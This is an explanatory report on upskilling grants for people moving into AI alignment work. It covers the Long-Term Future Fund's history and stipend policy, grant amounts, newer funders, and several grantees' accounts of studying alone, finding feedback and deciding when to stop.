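# What grantees report about funded self-study in AI alignment

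## What upskilling grants are and who has reported on them

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, and AI safety is the wider effort to prevent serious harm from AI. Many people come to this work from software engineering, mathematics or philosophy and need months of study before they can contribute. An upskilling grant pays one person to study for a set period, on a plan that the person wrote, in order to become able to work on AI safety. The core of the grant is a stipend that replaces the grantee's income, and some grants add money for tutoring or computing. The grantee chooses the material, the order and the pace.

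Many of these grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which is part of EA Funds. EA Funds pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The LTFF spent its share on reducing risks to humanity's long-term future, mainly the risk from AI.

Research grants differ in purpose from upskilling grants, as two decisions by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) show. In the fund's *April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019), the fund manager Oliver Habryka backed a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner, a PhD student working on how to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka doubted that the research would get far, and wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, without endorsements from other alignment researchers. Four years later the fund paid nine months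 of master's tuition for Gabriel Mukobi, a computer science student at Stanford. Some managers doubted Mukobi's research directions too, but Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explain in the LTFF's report on May 2023 to March 2024 that they did not treat those doubts as critical, because the grant was meant to build skills and a career. A tuition grant differs from an upskilling grant in that a university sets much of the plan, but in both cases the managers were judging the person more than the project.

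A place in a program is also different from an upskilling grant, because the organizers set the dates, provide the teachers or mentors, and often pay the participants. Jay Bailey (2022) writes in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* that he won a place in MATS partway through a six-month LTFF grant. MATS is a selective program that pairs junior researchers with alignment mentors, and it came with its own stipend. To avoid being paid twice for the same work, he did not count his weeks in MATS as grant time and planned to make up the missing six to eight weeks afterwards.

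The boundary between upskilling grants and research grants is less clear once people leave a program. MATS has offered its scholars a four-month extension if they had a mentor's endorsement and independent funding, which generally came from the LTFF or another outside funder. That funding is a research grant, even when the recipient was studying alone a year earlier.

### The money since 2019

Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 in the April 2019 round to learn current AI techniques and AI safety before starting a PhD in machine learning. It was the smallest of 23 grants, which also funded a biosecurity summit and prize books for mathematics olympiads. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) grants, Stag Lynn received $23,000 to spend a year building technical skills for AI safety. At that point, the fund was small and made upskilling grants only occasionally.

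The fund then grew very quickly. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Asya Bergal, 2023) gives figures from Bergal's years as a manager and then as chair. In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The average grant stayed about the same size, so spending grew because the fund made more grants. The share of applications funded also rose, from about one in six to three in ten. Part of the change was administrative, as Bergal replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications.

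These figures cover the whole fund, including research stipends, conferences, podcasts and new organizations, so it is hard to say how much went to upskilling. Of the roughly 260 grants that the LTFF listed publicly for January 2022 to April 2023, about thirty have "upskilling" or a close variant in their one-line description. This count misses grants that are plainly for study but described in other words, such as Bailey's, which is listed as support for work in machine learning for AI safety. It also overcounts slightly, since several of the thirty combine study with a research project. The number of upskilling grants is far below 263, but nobody has published the correct figure.

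Money became scarcer after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending a large source of funding for the same causes. The LTFF raised its standard for funding. Between May 2023 and March 2024, it paid out 141 grants worth $5.36 million and accepted 19 percent of applications, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in 2026, having made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. Its managers had decided to step back, and they explain in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that closing seemed more honest than handing the fund over, because donors had trusted them in particular. Some of them plan to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons.

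EA Funds has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time team and about $1 million to start with. Individuals can apply, but the new fund may not support a few months of study as readily as the old one did. EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of ways to find and develop people, including upskilling grants, and that it lacks organizations that can hire them. It wants to put early money into such organizations.

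### Courses and programs that the grantees mention

The same few courses and curricula recur in the grantees' accounts. AGI Safety Fundamentals is an introductory reading course on alignment that people take in discussion groups, and Alignment 201 is its follow-on course. MLAB is a machine-learning bootcamp curriculum from Redwood Research, an alignment research organization, and several people have worked through it on their own. ARENA is a taught program in London that covers the machine-learning engineering needed for alignment research, and people studying on their own also use its materials. ML Safety Scholars (MLSS) was a course in machine learning and its safety problems for newcomers.

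The others center on research projects. In AI Safety Camp, small teams form around a proposal and work on it for some months. SPAR asks mentors for a project plan, lets them choose from a pool of applicants, and expects a result after three months. MATS, which the early reports call SERI MATS, is the most prominent. Getting into it was at first a goal in itself for Bailey. AI Safety Support, an organization rather than a program, has helped newcomers plan their studies and administer their grants.

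### The public reports

Five people have published accounts that bear closely on self-study in alignment, one of them twice.

- Richard Möhn, *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). Möhn had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. The payer was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. The LTFF and a second fund, that of the EA Foundation, then rejected his applications.
- Jay Bailey, *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, from 2022. The LTFF paid for six months, and Bailey wrote after five.
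- Jay Bailey again, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a sequel covering 2023. It takes in MATS and then six months of funding for a research project, from a payer whom Bailey does not name.
- Alex Altair, *My first year in AI alignment*, on 2022. Altair mentions financial support from the community but gives no payer and no length. The LTFF's public list has a grant to him only from February 2023, after the year he describes.
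- A former software developer, *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, on 2022 to 2024. The money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking foundation, and from a bootcamp's stipend. The author does not say how long it lasted, only that it was not a stable income.
- A former contractor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organization, *Retrospective: 12 [sic] Months Since MIRI*. About three months of solitary study followed the end of the contract, then ARENA and two rounds of SPAR. The author mentions no grant. Savings may have covered the solitary months, but the account does not settle it.

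Only Möhn and Bailey state both who paid and for how long. Möhn's funding covered a mixture of research and study, so Bailey's first report is the only clear case of an upskilling grant, under the definition used here, with stated terms. The other accounts are still useful as evidence about self-directed study, since studying alone on savings is much like studying alone on a stipend, but they provide much less evidence about what a funder gets for its money.

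*How I made my career choices* is a later account by a technical safety researcher who spent about a year and a half acquiring skills and testing what suited them. Their route included a PhD, the seventh round of MATS and a series of research posts, but no self-study grant.

### Why there are so few, and why they lean toward success

Few grantees write about their experience, but the accounts that exist have attracted readers. Möhn's account of giving up became his most popular article on LessWrong, a forum where much informal discussion of alignment takes place. A year after his first report, Bailey was still getting messages from people who had found it.

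Grantees don't have to report publicly on their grants. The Long-Term Future Fund told applicants in its *May 2021* (2021) grant report that it could make anonymous grants, or refer them to private donors who needed no public report. Bergal later dropped mandatory public reporting for grantees. She also stopped requiring fund managers to write detailed explanations of their choices, because they had too many applications to handle. She argues that the fund could either inform the wider community or make more good grants, and that she cared more about the grants. She also thinks optional reporting brought in better applicants. She may well be right, but it also makes it harder to find out later how the grants turned out.

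Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked the LTFF to publish nothing about their grants, which totaled $1.41 million. By Bergal's figures, this was 11 percent of the funding the LTFF recommended in that period. Other grantees agreed to be listed anonymously. About a third of the roughly thirty upskilling grants in the public list are anonymous, including the largest, $110,000 for a full year. Zhang and colleagues report that over the next eleven months, 25 grantees asked for anonymity and 13 asked for no public report. Linchuan Zhang, the main author, had by then become a little more skeptical of anonymous grants. He suspected that some people asked for privacy only because having a public funder can be a nuisance. He found this understandable in each case but bad for everyone's knowledge overall. Another manager disagreed with him.

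Privacy explains only part of the gap, though. An entry in a grants database gives the grantee's name, the sum and the purpose, but not how the funded months went. Most of the grantees listed never published an account of that.

Grantees who do write about their grants tend to do so when things are going well. Bailey published his first report days after MATS invited him to Berkeley, and his sequel after the British government's AI safety task force had hired him. The former MIRI contractor had already found a job in AI security. The former software developer had recently won a bounty from the UK's AI Safety Institute for designing a test of AI models. Altair was still working on his project and said he was unsure whether it was worth much. Only Möhn wrote while leaving the field. One departure among five authors can't be used to estimate how often grantees leave, because someone who used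 the money, found no job and went back to software has little reason to announce it.

When a reader of the sequel raised survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members who lasted, Bailey replied that this was the main reason he had written about his mistakes. He added that people see the field's more impressive results because they are impressive, and then assume those results are average. He was talking about research output, but the point applies just as well to retrospectives.

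Even a candid report depends on when its author wrote it. Bailey wrote his first report in 2022, just after MATS admitted him, and he treated admission as the payoff. A year later, he thought he had got little done at MATS. He also thought one of his mistakes had been aiming to get in, rather than aiming to do good research in a particular subfield.

Möhn also changed his explanation of why his four years had ended in failure. Two weeks after publishing, he added that his biggest strategic mistake had been chasing results from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 on the basics of machine learning. By December 2020, he thought that doing projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, and that programming-language theory, which already interested him, might have been the better area.

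The particulars in these accounts, such as the material covered, the hours worked and who paid, deserve more trust than the explanations. The weakest part is the claim about what would have happened without the money. Jay Bailey is confident that he would have needed far longer to learn the same things without the grant. This is plausible because he had a full-time job, but it is his own estimate, and no one can check how quickly he would have learned if he had kept working and studied in the evenings.

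## Planning the study and setting the budget

When Jay Bailey applied to the LTFF in 2022, he had been a software engineer for three and a half years, first at Amazon and then in senior jobs elsewhere. His computer science degree had included little mathematics and came from a university he estimates is ranked around 1,000th. His only machine learning experience was half of fast.ai, an online course he was taking in his spare time.

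His success doesn't show how much background an applicant needs because, as he points out in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, he doesn't know whether he was an obvious choice or a borderline one. The fund had loose criteria. It wanted evidence that applicants could do the work or study they proposed, which could come from experience, credentials or an unusually good application.

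### The study plan

The LTFF advised applicants to spend one to two hours on the form, which was realistic only for people who already had a study plan. Bailey took longer, and later found out that his plan was more detailed than the fund required. He still thinks the detail was worthwhile, but he thinks the time he spent editing was wasted.

Other people improved the plan a good deal. AI Safety Support helped him draft it, and he then asked people at the labs where he wanted to work for comments. They told him which prerequisites he could drop or postpone. He had expected to finish a full course in linear algebra before he touched PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, but this was far from necessary. He moved much of the mathematics to study alongside the engineering. Beginners can't easily judge what a job requires, so it makes sense to get this advice before the stipend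 starts.

Bailey also set aside a significant part of the plan for a subfield he would choose later. He had barely started machine learning, so any choice would have been a guess. Leaving this part open meant he could change direction and still do what the fund had agreed to pay for. He eventually used it to study transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models.

His next round of funding was less flexible. He accepted six months of support for a project in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behavior, before realizing that this kind of research didn't suit him. He made himself useful on the project as an engineer, but he had committed to a subject too early.

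Funders now expect plans to change. BlueDot, which also runs AI safety courses, requires applicants for its *Career Transition Grants* to have a serious hypothesis about how they might contribute and a way to test it, but not a fixed career plan. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, takes a similar view. Its *Career development and transition funding* profiles past recipients, including Bryce Cai, who planned to spend his grant on introductory AI safety projects. He dropped that plan when a biosecurity organization offered him an internship, which led to a job. Cai's case is evidence that the foundation permits such changes, but it may not be typical because the foundation chose which recipients to profile.

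A plan can also include a condition for giving up. In a reply to a reader of *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey said roughly that he would leave the field if he couldn't get a job in it and failed twice to get funding.

### How much to ask for

Bailey spent days deciding how much to request. He knew that most people ask for too little, but he still balked at his own numbers, and he had no other grants to compare them with. He gave the fund options of 50, 75 and 100 percent of his contractor income, and told the managers that he didn't expect 100 percent and might turn down 50. They gave him 75 percent, plus some money for tutoring and computing.

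As a rule of thumb, the LTFF commonly offered new grantees a stipend of about 70 percent of what they could earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to live. The manager handling an application estimated that salary and compared the result with the request. If the two were close, the fund paid what the applicant had asked for. If they were far apart, the manager considered changing the amount, but was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. An applicant who asked for too little could therefore receive less than the fund would have been willing to pay. Bailey's three figures were a sensible response, because they told the fund what he would accept without committing him to the lowest number.

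His 75 percent is close to the fund's 70, but the two may be percentages of different kinds of pay. Contractors often earn more than employees because they get no paid leave or benefits, and the fund was estimating an industry salary.

The managers wanted to pay enough that capable people wouldn't go to industry, where some could earn over $400,000 a year for similar research. They also wanted to deter people who saw a grant as easy money with little supervision. Oliver Habryka liked having a fairly objective standard because applicants could work out for themselves what to expect.

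The LTFF also provided no health insurance, office or operations support, and its stipends were less secure than a job. Habryka thought that self-employed people should generally get 20 to 40 percent more than employees to cover such costs. If a stipend set at 70 percent of an industry salary had to cover them too, it was worth only 50 to 58 percent of that salary. After FTX collapsed, he wondered whether the fund should cut stipends substantially anyway and accept losing some talented people.

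One reader on the EA Forum thought academic pay would be a fairer comparison, because most of the individual grantees seemed to be doing academic research. Another replied that professors are partly rewarded with prestige and tenure, which the LTFF couldn't provide, so it had to compete on pay. Commenters also disagreed about what academics earn. One found that a computer science professor at Berkeley earned over $300,000, while another found a salary of about $150,000 for an assistant professor in their second year. A third pointed out that most grantees were at the level of graduate students, postdocs or early professors, so famous professors were a poor comparison.

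The right salary to use when setting a grant depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. Bailey would have gone on writing software, so a professor's salary is a poor guide to how much money he needed to stop. Someone who would otherwise live on a PhD stipend could afford to study for much less than 70 percent of an industry salary. Paying them the industry rate leads to little extra study, though it might keep them from going to industry later.

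### What the fund paid

The LTFF's study grants varied widely. The table gives some examples from the fund's public list for 2022 and early 2023, with monthly amounts rounded. The list omits the length of Bailey's grant, so the table uses the length he gives in his own account.

| Grantee | Purpose | Decision | Total | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Bailey | Machine learning for AI safety | June 2022 | $79,120 | 6 | $13,200 |
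| Simon Skade | Independent study of the alignment problem | August 2022 | $35,625 | 3 | $11,900 |
| Simon Möller | A curriculum and a project, to move into technical safety | November 2022 | $65,000 | 6 | $10,800 |
| Chu Chen | Upskilling in technical alignment research | November 2022 | $96,000 | 12 | $8,000 |
| Brian Porter | Research and upskilling, to move from academic philosophy | September 2022 | $60,000 | 12 | $5,000 |
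| Mateusz Bagiński | Mathematics, machine learning and alignment, with some project work | April 2023 | $14,136 | 6 | $2,400 |
| Luca De Leo | Study to enter AI safety research, with related projects | August 2022 | $14,000 | 12 | $1,200 |

Bailey's grant paid about eleven times as much per month as De Leo's. Local salaries, previous earnings and the size of the request probably explain much of the gap, but the list doesn't include any of them. It also doesn't separate stipends from other costs, and some of these people may have had other income. An applicant in 2022 could have learned from these grants that $10,000 a month was not an absurd request, but not what a normal rate was.

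Bailey's grant cost about $150 per hour of study, assuming that he studied 20 hours a week for 26 weeks, as he estimated, and spent the full $79,120, including the tutoring and computing money. At the 25 hours a week he had planned, the cost would have been about $120 per hour. He made his request in Australian dollars, so these figures also assume that the fund converted the amount to US dollars before publishing it. If it didn't, the real cost was roughly 30 percent lower.

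Comparing $150 with an hourly wage would be misleading because Bailey counted hours of mostly concentrated work, and few people manage 40 of those in a 40-hour week at the office. The figure is more useful for deciding what else to put in the budget. Bailey argues that tutoring is cheap compared with replacing a professional's salary. In an $80,000 grant, spending $4,000 on tutoring pays for itself if the grantee learns a little over 5 percent faster, but the same amount would be more than a quarter of De Leo's grant.

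### Tax, delays and other income

AI Safety Support, which administered Bailey's grant, held the tutoring and computing money and gave him a card to spend it with. Because he never received that money personally, he didn't owe tax on it. He also didn't have to worry about withholding tax during the year.

This arrangement was in Australia, and the rules differ elsewhere. In the United States, a stipend can be taxable even though it isn't a salary. NIAID's *Is my National Research Service Award individual fellowship stipend considered taxable salary?* explains that holders of that government research fellowship owe federal income tax on their stipends, and sometimes state tax. BlueDot calls its career grants fellowships and says they are neither a salary nor a contract for services. As a British organization, it doesn't issue American tax forms, and it tells grantees to consult an adviser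 in their own country. Tax may reduce the amount a grantee can spend, so it's worth finding out how much is owed before settling on a budget.

Funding decisions can also be slow, so it would be rash to resign from a job while an application is pending. The LTFF's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days, but Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* gives a mean of 54 days across the fund's whole history. The mean was much higher because a few applicants waited a very long time. Most managers worked on the fund for only a few hours a week alongside other jobs, and applications had multiplied. Bergal eventually changed the application form to warn people that the fund might miss their deadlines and to suggest that they apply elsewhere too. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 wrote twice over the next four months without getting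 a reply.

These risks matter more for people with dependents. *Grantees how do you structure your finances and career*, a question on the EA Forum, asks whether grants are viable for someone mid-career who wants stability while raising a family. A six-month grant can work for such a person if they have savings or an employer who would take them back, but the stipend alone doesn't provide that stability.

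Grantees also need to know what happens if they find other income. Bailey owed six to eight weeks after MATS. On AI Safety Support's advice, he planned to repay the money for those weeks only if he couldn't make them up, for example because a better opportunity came up first. At the average weekly cost of his grant, they were worth $18,000 to $24,000. Some funders now cover this in their terms. Coefficient Giving requires grantees to report any other income during the grant period, and may change the grant's amount or dates. BlueDot asks for the remaining money back if a grantee takes a full-time job.

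### Who pays for self-study in late 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) no longer takes applications, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. The LTFF had about $3.7 million left when it announced its closure in August 2026. Its managers kept about $2.8 million of this for existing applications and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders consider the same pool of applications. Individuals can apply to Lightcone Commons, which plans a funding round about every three months.

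Coefficient Giving's program is the closest replacement. It explicitly covers independent study, and one of its examples of a suitable applicant is a recent physics PhD who wants to spend six months on a self-guided machine learning curriculum and some interpretability projects. BlueDot's *Grants* lists two relevant programs as open at any time. The LTFF's successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, supports training for researchers, among other things.

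| Program | Amount | Time to a decision | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, career development and transition | No published range | Aims for six weeks | Proposal and personal statement of up to 250 words each; open to any country |
| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About two weeks | Full-time only; weekly updates and a final report |
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About five days | A short plan and a budget |
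| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–$150,000 | No published target | Mainly early-stage projects |

BlueDot supervises its larger grants more closely than Bailey had to plan for, and it gives more weight to results. Applicants need to show recent, concrete action, such as research, writing or technical work, and list the outputs and decision points they expect. Bailey could have pointed to his engineering career, since BlueDot accepts strong work from other fields, but half an online course would have been weak evidence that he was already moving into AI safety. BlueDot has made 84 of these grants, totaling $5.3 million, for an average of about $63,000.

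Rapid Grants are easier to apply for because the form takes 15 minutes, and BlueDot allows people to spend them on learning and living costs. They are usually small, averaging a little over $3,000. The maximum of $20,000 would have lasted about six weeks at the rate the LTFF paid Bailey, or just over seventeen months at De Leo's rate.

Where an applicant lives can rule out some of these options. BlueDot can't send money to about two dozen countries and territories, including India, China and Russia, but Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from anywhere. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, but would still make the final decision on its own grants. Applicants to the Transformative AI Fund may wait longer at first, because EA Funds has warned that responses will be slow while its new team settles in.

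## How the months of study went

When MATS invited Jay Bailey to Berkeley, he had completed about 18 to 20 of the 26 weeks his LTFF grant paid for. He estimated that he studied 20 hours a week, which comes to 360 to 400 hours.

### What Bailey learned

In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, Bailey says he learned linear algebra and basic probability solidly, but single-variable calculus and the first half of multivariable calculus poorly. In machine learning, he reproduced several reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train a system by trial and error with rewards. He also worked through about 75 percent of the MLAB curriculum and built a transformer from scratch. He formed a group to take the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and finished it with them.

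Most of this is his own assessment, but there is some outside evidence. The teaching material for the online version of ARENA included his explanation of DQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each possible action will bring. MATS also admitted him. His list of achievements also includes some small experiments on language models, but he notes that he did those during MATS.

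Bailey had planned about 25 hours a week of deep work, the writer Cal Newport's term for concentrated work without distractions. Newport considers four hours a day a lot, and Bailey's plan required five. He ended up working about 20 hours a week, most of it deep work, with 30 hours in his best weeks and 15 in his worst. He had worried about losing motivation, but he did some work every week.

Even so, he felt guilty about the missing hours, and from week to week he often felt he wasn't getting much done. He was pleased only when he looked back at the whole list. A grantee who judges progress by how the last week felt could easily give up on a grant that is going fine, so it's worth keeping a record of finished work.

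### The choices he thinks mattered

Bailey studied mathematics alongside the engineering instead of finishing it first. The linear algebra became useful when he reached transformers, which consist largely of matrix multiplications. By the end of the grant he wanted to learn much more mathematics, and planned to work through school competition problems and a rigorous linear algebra textbook.

He later had doubts about this approach. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, he says the textbook gave him a very good grasp of some concepts he needed, but he spent more time on it than learning them required. He also regrets working on his weakness in mathematics instead of building on his strength in engineering. His experience suggests that aspiring research engineers can learn mathematics when a task calls for it, though it is a less useful guide for future theorists.

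He hired tutors for mathematics, reinforcement learning concepts and MLAB, and thinks they all sped up his learning quite a bit. He didn't measure this, but it's easy to believe, because someone working through a programming curriculum alone can spend a day on a single misunderstanding.

After a couple of months, Bailey switched from reinforcement learning to transformers. He had reproduced the reinforcement-learning algorithms and had meant to go deeper, but he could see that the field was moving toward language models. He thinks he probably wouldn't have got into MATS without the switch. That seems right, since the mentor who took him, Owain Evans, was working on language models.

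### Möhn's four years

Richard Möhn changed direction more often and got less from it. As a research student in Japan in 2016, he ran experiments on interrupting reinforcement-learning systems. He then began implementing a planning algorithm, hoping that BERI, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risk, would hire him. Ought, an AI research organization, turned him down for a job, but he still improved some of its software. With funding from Paul Christiano, he built a program based on one of Christiano's ideas, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of themselves. In 2019 he wrote up 23 possible research projects, chose one, and studied the basics of machine learning for the third time.

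Bailey could use what he already knew about neural networks when he switched to transformers. Möhn felt that he had started from scratch each time.

*I'm leaving AI alignment* opens with Möhn's diagram of what independent research requires. He puts funding first because it enables everything else. It pays for time to study and do research, and for travel to meet other researchers. Study gives the researcher knowledge, which leads to results. Relationships also improve results, because other people give feedback, answer technical questions and offer encouragement. Both results and relationships then help the researcher get more funding.

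The same loop works against a researcher who falls behind. Möhn's results weren't good enough to convince Christiano to keep funding him, and he hadn't built strong relationships with people who could have vouched for him to other funders. AI Safety Camp accepted him in 2020 and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't raise the money to live on while he took part.

He told a reader that more funding would have unblocked every cycle in the diagram. This is doubtful, because some of his problems had little to do with money. He says he spent a lot of time on Japanese, sports and what he calls dawdling. He noticed the dawdling only in late 2019 and got it under control in early 2020, when his funding was already ending. Job applications took him up to a week each and distracted him badly from research.

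He also had no one to tell him he was doing things in the wrong order. In the same exchange, he said he wished he'd had weekly video calls with a patient mentor from the beginning of 2016. He later added that this mentor should have noticed his weak foundations and told him to study whatever AI topic he liked for a year or two. Without such advice, more money might have paid for another project he wasn't ready for.

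Another reader suggested working as a machine-learning engineer at an ordinary company for a year or two and then joining a safety team, which would require no grant. Möhn agreed that this would have made sense and couldn't remember why he had dismissed it. By then he had taken a software job, though he still coordinated applications for a later AI Safety Camp.

### Too much reading, and a project that ran too long

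The former software developer with Open Philanthropy support had several years of senior experience and planned to spend about six months on the whole transition, aiming for a research engineering job at an AI lab before the end of 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine that February, and the developer emigrated in the summer while trying to learn a new field. The developer also read English too slowly, and now thinks that keeping up with the literature requires reading 200 to 300 words a minute.

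The developer also spent too much time on theory, mainly reading the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and taking notes, despite being much better suited to practical engineering. The developer advises spending about 60 percent of the time on theory and 40 percent on practice, rather than 90 and 10. Bailey took the same course and found it valuable, but he was writing code for much of that time.

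In 2023 the developer made the opposite mistake by spending 453 hours on one AI Safety Camp project over 10 to 12 months, more than Bailey had spent on all his study when he wrote his first report. The project led to a paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, but the developer thinks the team should have published what it had when the camp ended, because the extra months didn't improve the results. By comparison, the test that won a bounty from the UK's AI Safety Institute took about three weeks to build.

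The developer concludes that newcomers should start with one- or two-month projects that senior researchers have approved. The bounty supports this only weakly, because it came after two years of learning and could easily have gone to someone else. The 453 hours are better evidence, because the team had a natural stopping point and carried on anyway.

### Working alone

Jay Bailey never mentions loneliness in his first report, though he may still have been lonely. He saw other people regularly. Besides meeting with his tutors and course group, he founded AI Safety Brisbane, a local discussion group, and helped run a weekend workshop. When a reader asked how he had become better at judging research agendas, he gave much of the credit to talking ideas through with the course group. He added that this was only intuition, because he couldn't know what would have happened if he had read the material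 alone.

**Feedback.** Alex Altair had much less contact with other researchers. For his final project in AGI Safety Fundamentals, he spent four weeks trying to work out what optimization is, and the project then took up most of 2022. He had no research partner or mentor, and nobody he regularly talked to about the work. In *My first year in AI alignment*, he describes waking up every day and having to decide what to do, when he almost never had a clear reason to choose one thing over another. He couldn't tell whether he should spend half a year on mathematics textbooks. When he explained his ideas, people found no serious faults in them, but nobody said they would use them.

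Part of this comes with the subject, because early theoretical work gives anyone little feedback. Altair still calls his lack of collaborators an ongoing failure, and says he isn't quite extroverted enough to fix it. He doesn't complain of loneliness, and describes himself as socially resilient.

Publishing the account brought Altair some of the feedback he had lacked. One reader wrote that being able to answer any question about optimization would be hugely valuable. Another was trying to write something similar, expected Altair's version to be better, and urged him to share what he had. Altair replied that this helped him judge what the work was worth. He could probably have found out sooner by asking people who were working on the same question.

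Altair has a lifelong attention problem, and halfway through the year he discovered body-doubling, which means having someone sit beside him while he works. He hired graduate students who had their own computer work to do, paid them minimum wage, and spent about a fifth of the time explaining his problems to them. Each extra hour he scheduled gave him another hour of research, so his research time was limited by the difficulty of finding people to cover more than 40 hours a week.

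A shared office can provide some of the same help. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes a two-month trial of independent research funded by the LTFF. The researcher worked at home for the first month and in a local effective altruism office for the second. Much of the difficulty at home was having no one to tell them whether they had done enough for the day, and they warn that taking a day off can bring guilt. The researcher says that having a desk in the office made a lot of difference, because coworkers forced them to take breaks, listened when they were stuck and gave quick feedback. The month of practice they already had may also have helped.

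Without colleagues, it's also easy to spend weeks on something that other people already know. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) describes a sabbatical spent learning AI safety. The author trained small neural networks to memorize random facts and found that they could store about two bits per parameter, which turned out to be a standard result. The author had looked for collaborators, but schedules conflicted, and members of the author's own online community were mostly interested in game development. Working alone did little harm, since the aim was to learn and the author dropped weak projects quickly. The author later found collaborators by joining MATS.

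Bailey's interpretability project in 2023 went badly at first, even though he had a collaborator, Joseph Bloom. They were studying a Decision Transformer, a model that learns to predict another AI system's moves by training on records of that system succeeding at a task. They hoped to find something like goals inside the model. Both had been living in Australia, but Bloom moved to Britain.

Bailey already had reason to think he wasn't suited to this research. In a two-week sprint for a second MATS application, he had fallen behind his teammate in the first week, and after they split up he had no idea how to continue. By then he had accepted the funding for the work with Bloom.

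One grantee had trouble getting the software to run, and then putting in the hours. He took the second for a general productivity problem, but eventually realized that he didn't know how to start the tasks. Sometimes he needed more information and didn't ask for it, because he assumed a smarter person would have managed without it. He now thinks this was silly, since he needed the information whether or not needing it was his fault.

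Their solution was for Bloom to keep a list of engineering jobs that he wanted done but hadn't got to, and for Bailey to do them. Bailey uses the economic idea of comparative advantage to explain why this helped. If Bloom is five times as productive as Bailey at research but only twice as productive at engineering, an hour of Bailey's engineering saves Bloom half an hour. In that half hour, Bloom can produce two and a half times as much research as Bailey would have produced in the full hour. The tasks were small, so Bloom didn't spend much time explaining them. In the post they published, the analysis was almost entirely Bloom's, but Bailey had made or improved many of the figures.

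Bailey advises people to look for a cause in their situation before blaming themselves, especially when the work is much harder to do than their past jobs were. He had averaged 20 hours a week on his study grant, which was good evidence that he wasn't simply lazy. Someone straight from university may not have a comparison like that.

### When to stop

Some people keep studying until they are too exhausted to do anything else in the field. The commenter RandomizeControlled gives an example in *How many EAs failed in high risk, high reward projects?* (2022). This person quit a job in 2017 and taught themselves machine learning for about a year. They had checked the plan with several people, including a career adviser. No safety organization offered them a job, and by then they were too burned out even to interview for ordinary machine-learning work, so they went back to web development.

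RandomizeControlled now recommends a hard deadline for returning to the job market, less than four to six months away and certainly less than twelve, unless the person has made substantial progress that someone else is excited about. Requiring someone else's excitement is useful because it doesn't rely on the learner's own opinion. Altair would have found this requirement hard to meet, because he had worked on optimization for most of a year before readers told him how much they wanted the results.

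Excitement can fade when it doesn't lead to a job. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes how a former software developer in Canada took a master's degree in policy, paid for by scholarships. People in the field kept telling the author they sounded extremely well qualified. A year after finishing a government internship, the author hadn't had a single job interview, had lost the motivation to keep up with new work, and stopped.

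Rejections can mislead people too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with professionals trying to enter the field and people who hire for it. One organization had received 670 applications for a single position, and one rejection from a job like that is hardly evidence that a candidate lacks skill. Many candidates learned little or nothing about why they had failed, so they couldn't tell whether they lacked skill or had applied at a bad time.

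Bailey's rule was to leave if he failed to find a job and twice failed to get funding, but he never had to use it. Möhn doesn't mention having such a rule, but he left in nearly the same circumstances. Two funds had rejected him, and he knew of no alignment organization that would hire him remotely.

One bad result can't trigger the rule, but its threshold of two failed grant applications is easy to reach. If each decision were independent, an applicant with average chances would fail twice in a row about half the time at the LTFF's earlier acceptance rate of 30 percent, and two-thirds of the time at its later rate of 19 percent. Bailey's rule also has no time limit, so someone with savings could keep looking for a job for years without applying for funding a second time. Adding a date, as RandomizeControlled suggests, would prevent that.

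## Whether a structured program would have served better

Jay Bailey has tried both studying alone and joining a program, and he later thought he had got little done in the program.

### Bailey at MATS

Bailey gives several reasons for this in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. Because his goal was to get in, he applied to a wide range of mentors who might take him and whose work was at least somewhat relevant to him. Two accepted him. Beth Barnes worked on evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and Owain Evans worked on aligning language models. Bailey chose Evans because he doubted that governments or AI companies would act on a frightening test result. He didn't know that Barnes's team was already evaluating GPT-4, and he thinks he might have found out if he had talked to both mentors before choosing. He wasn't very excited about the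 work he had signed up for.

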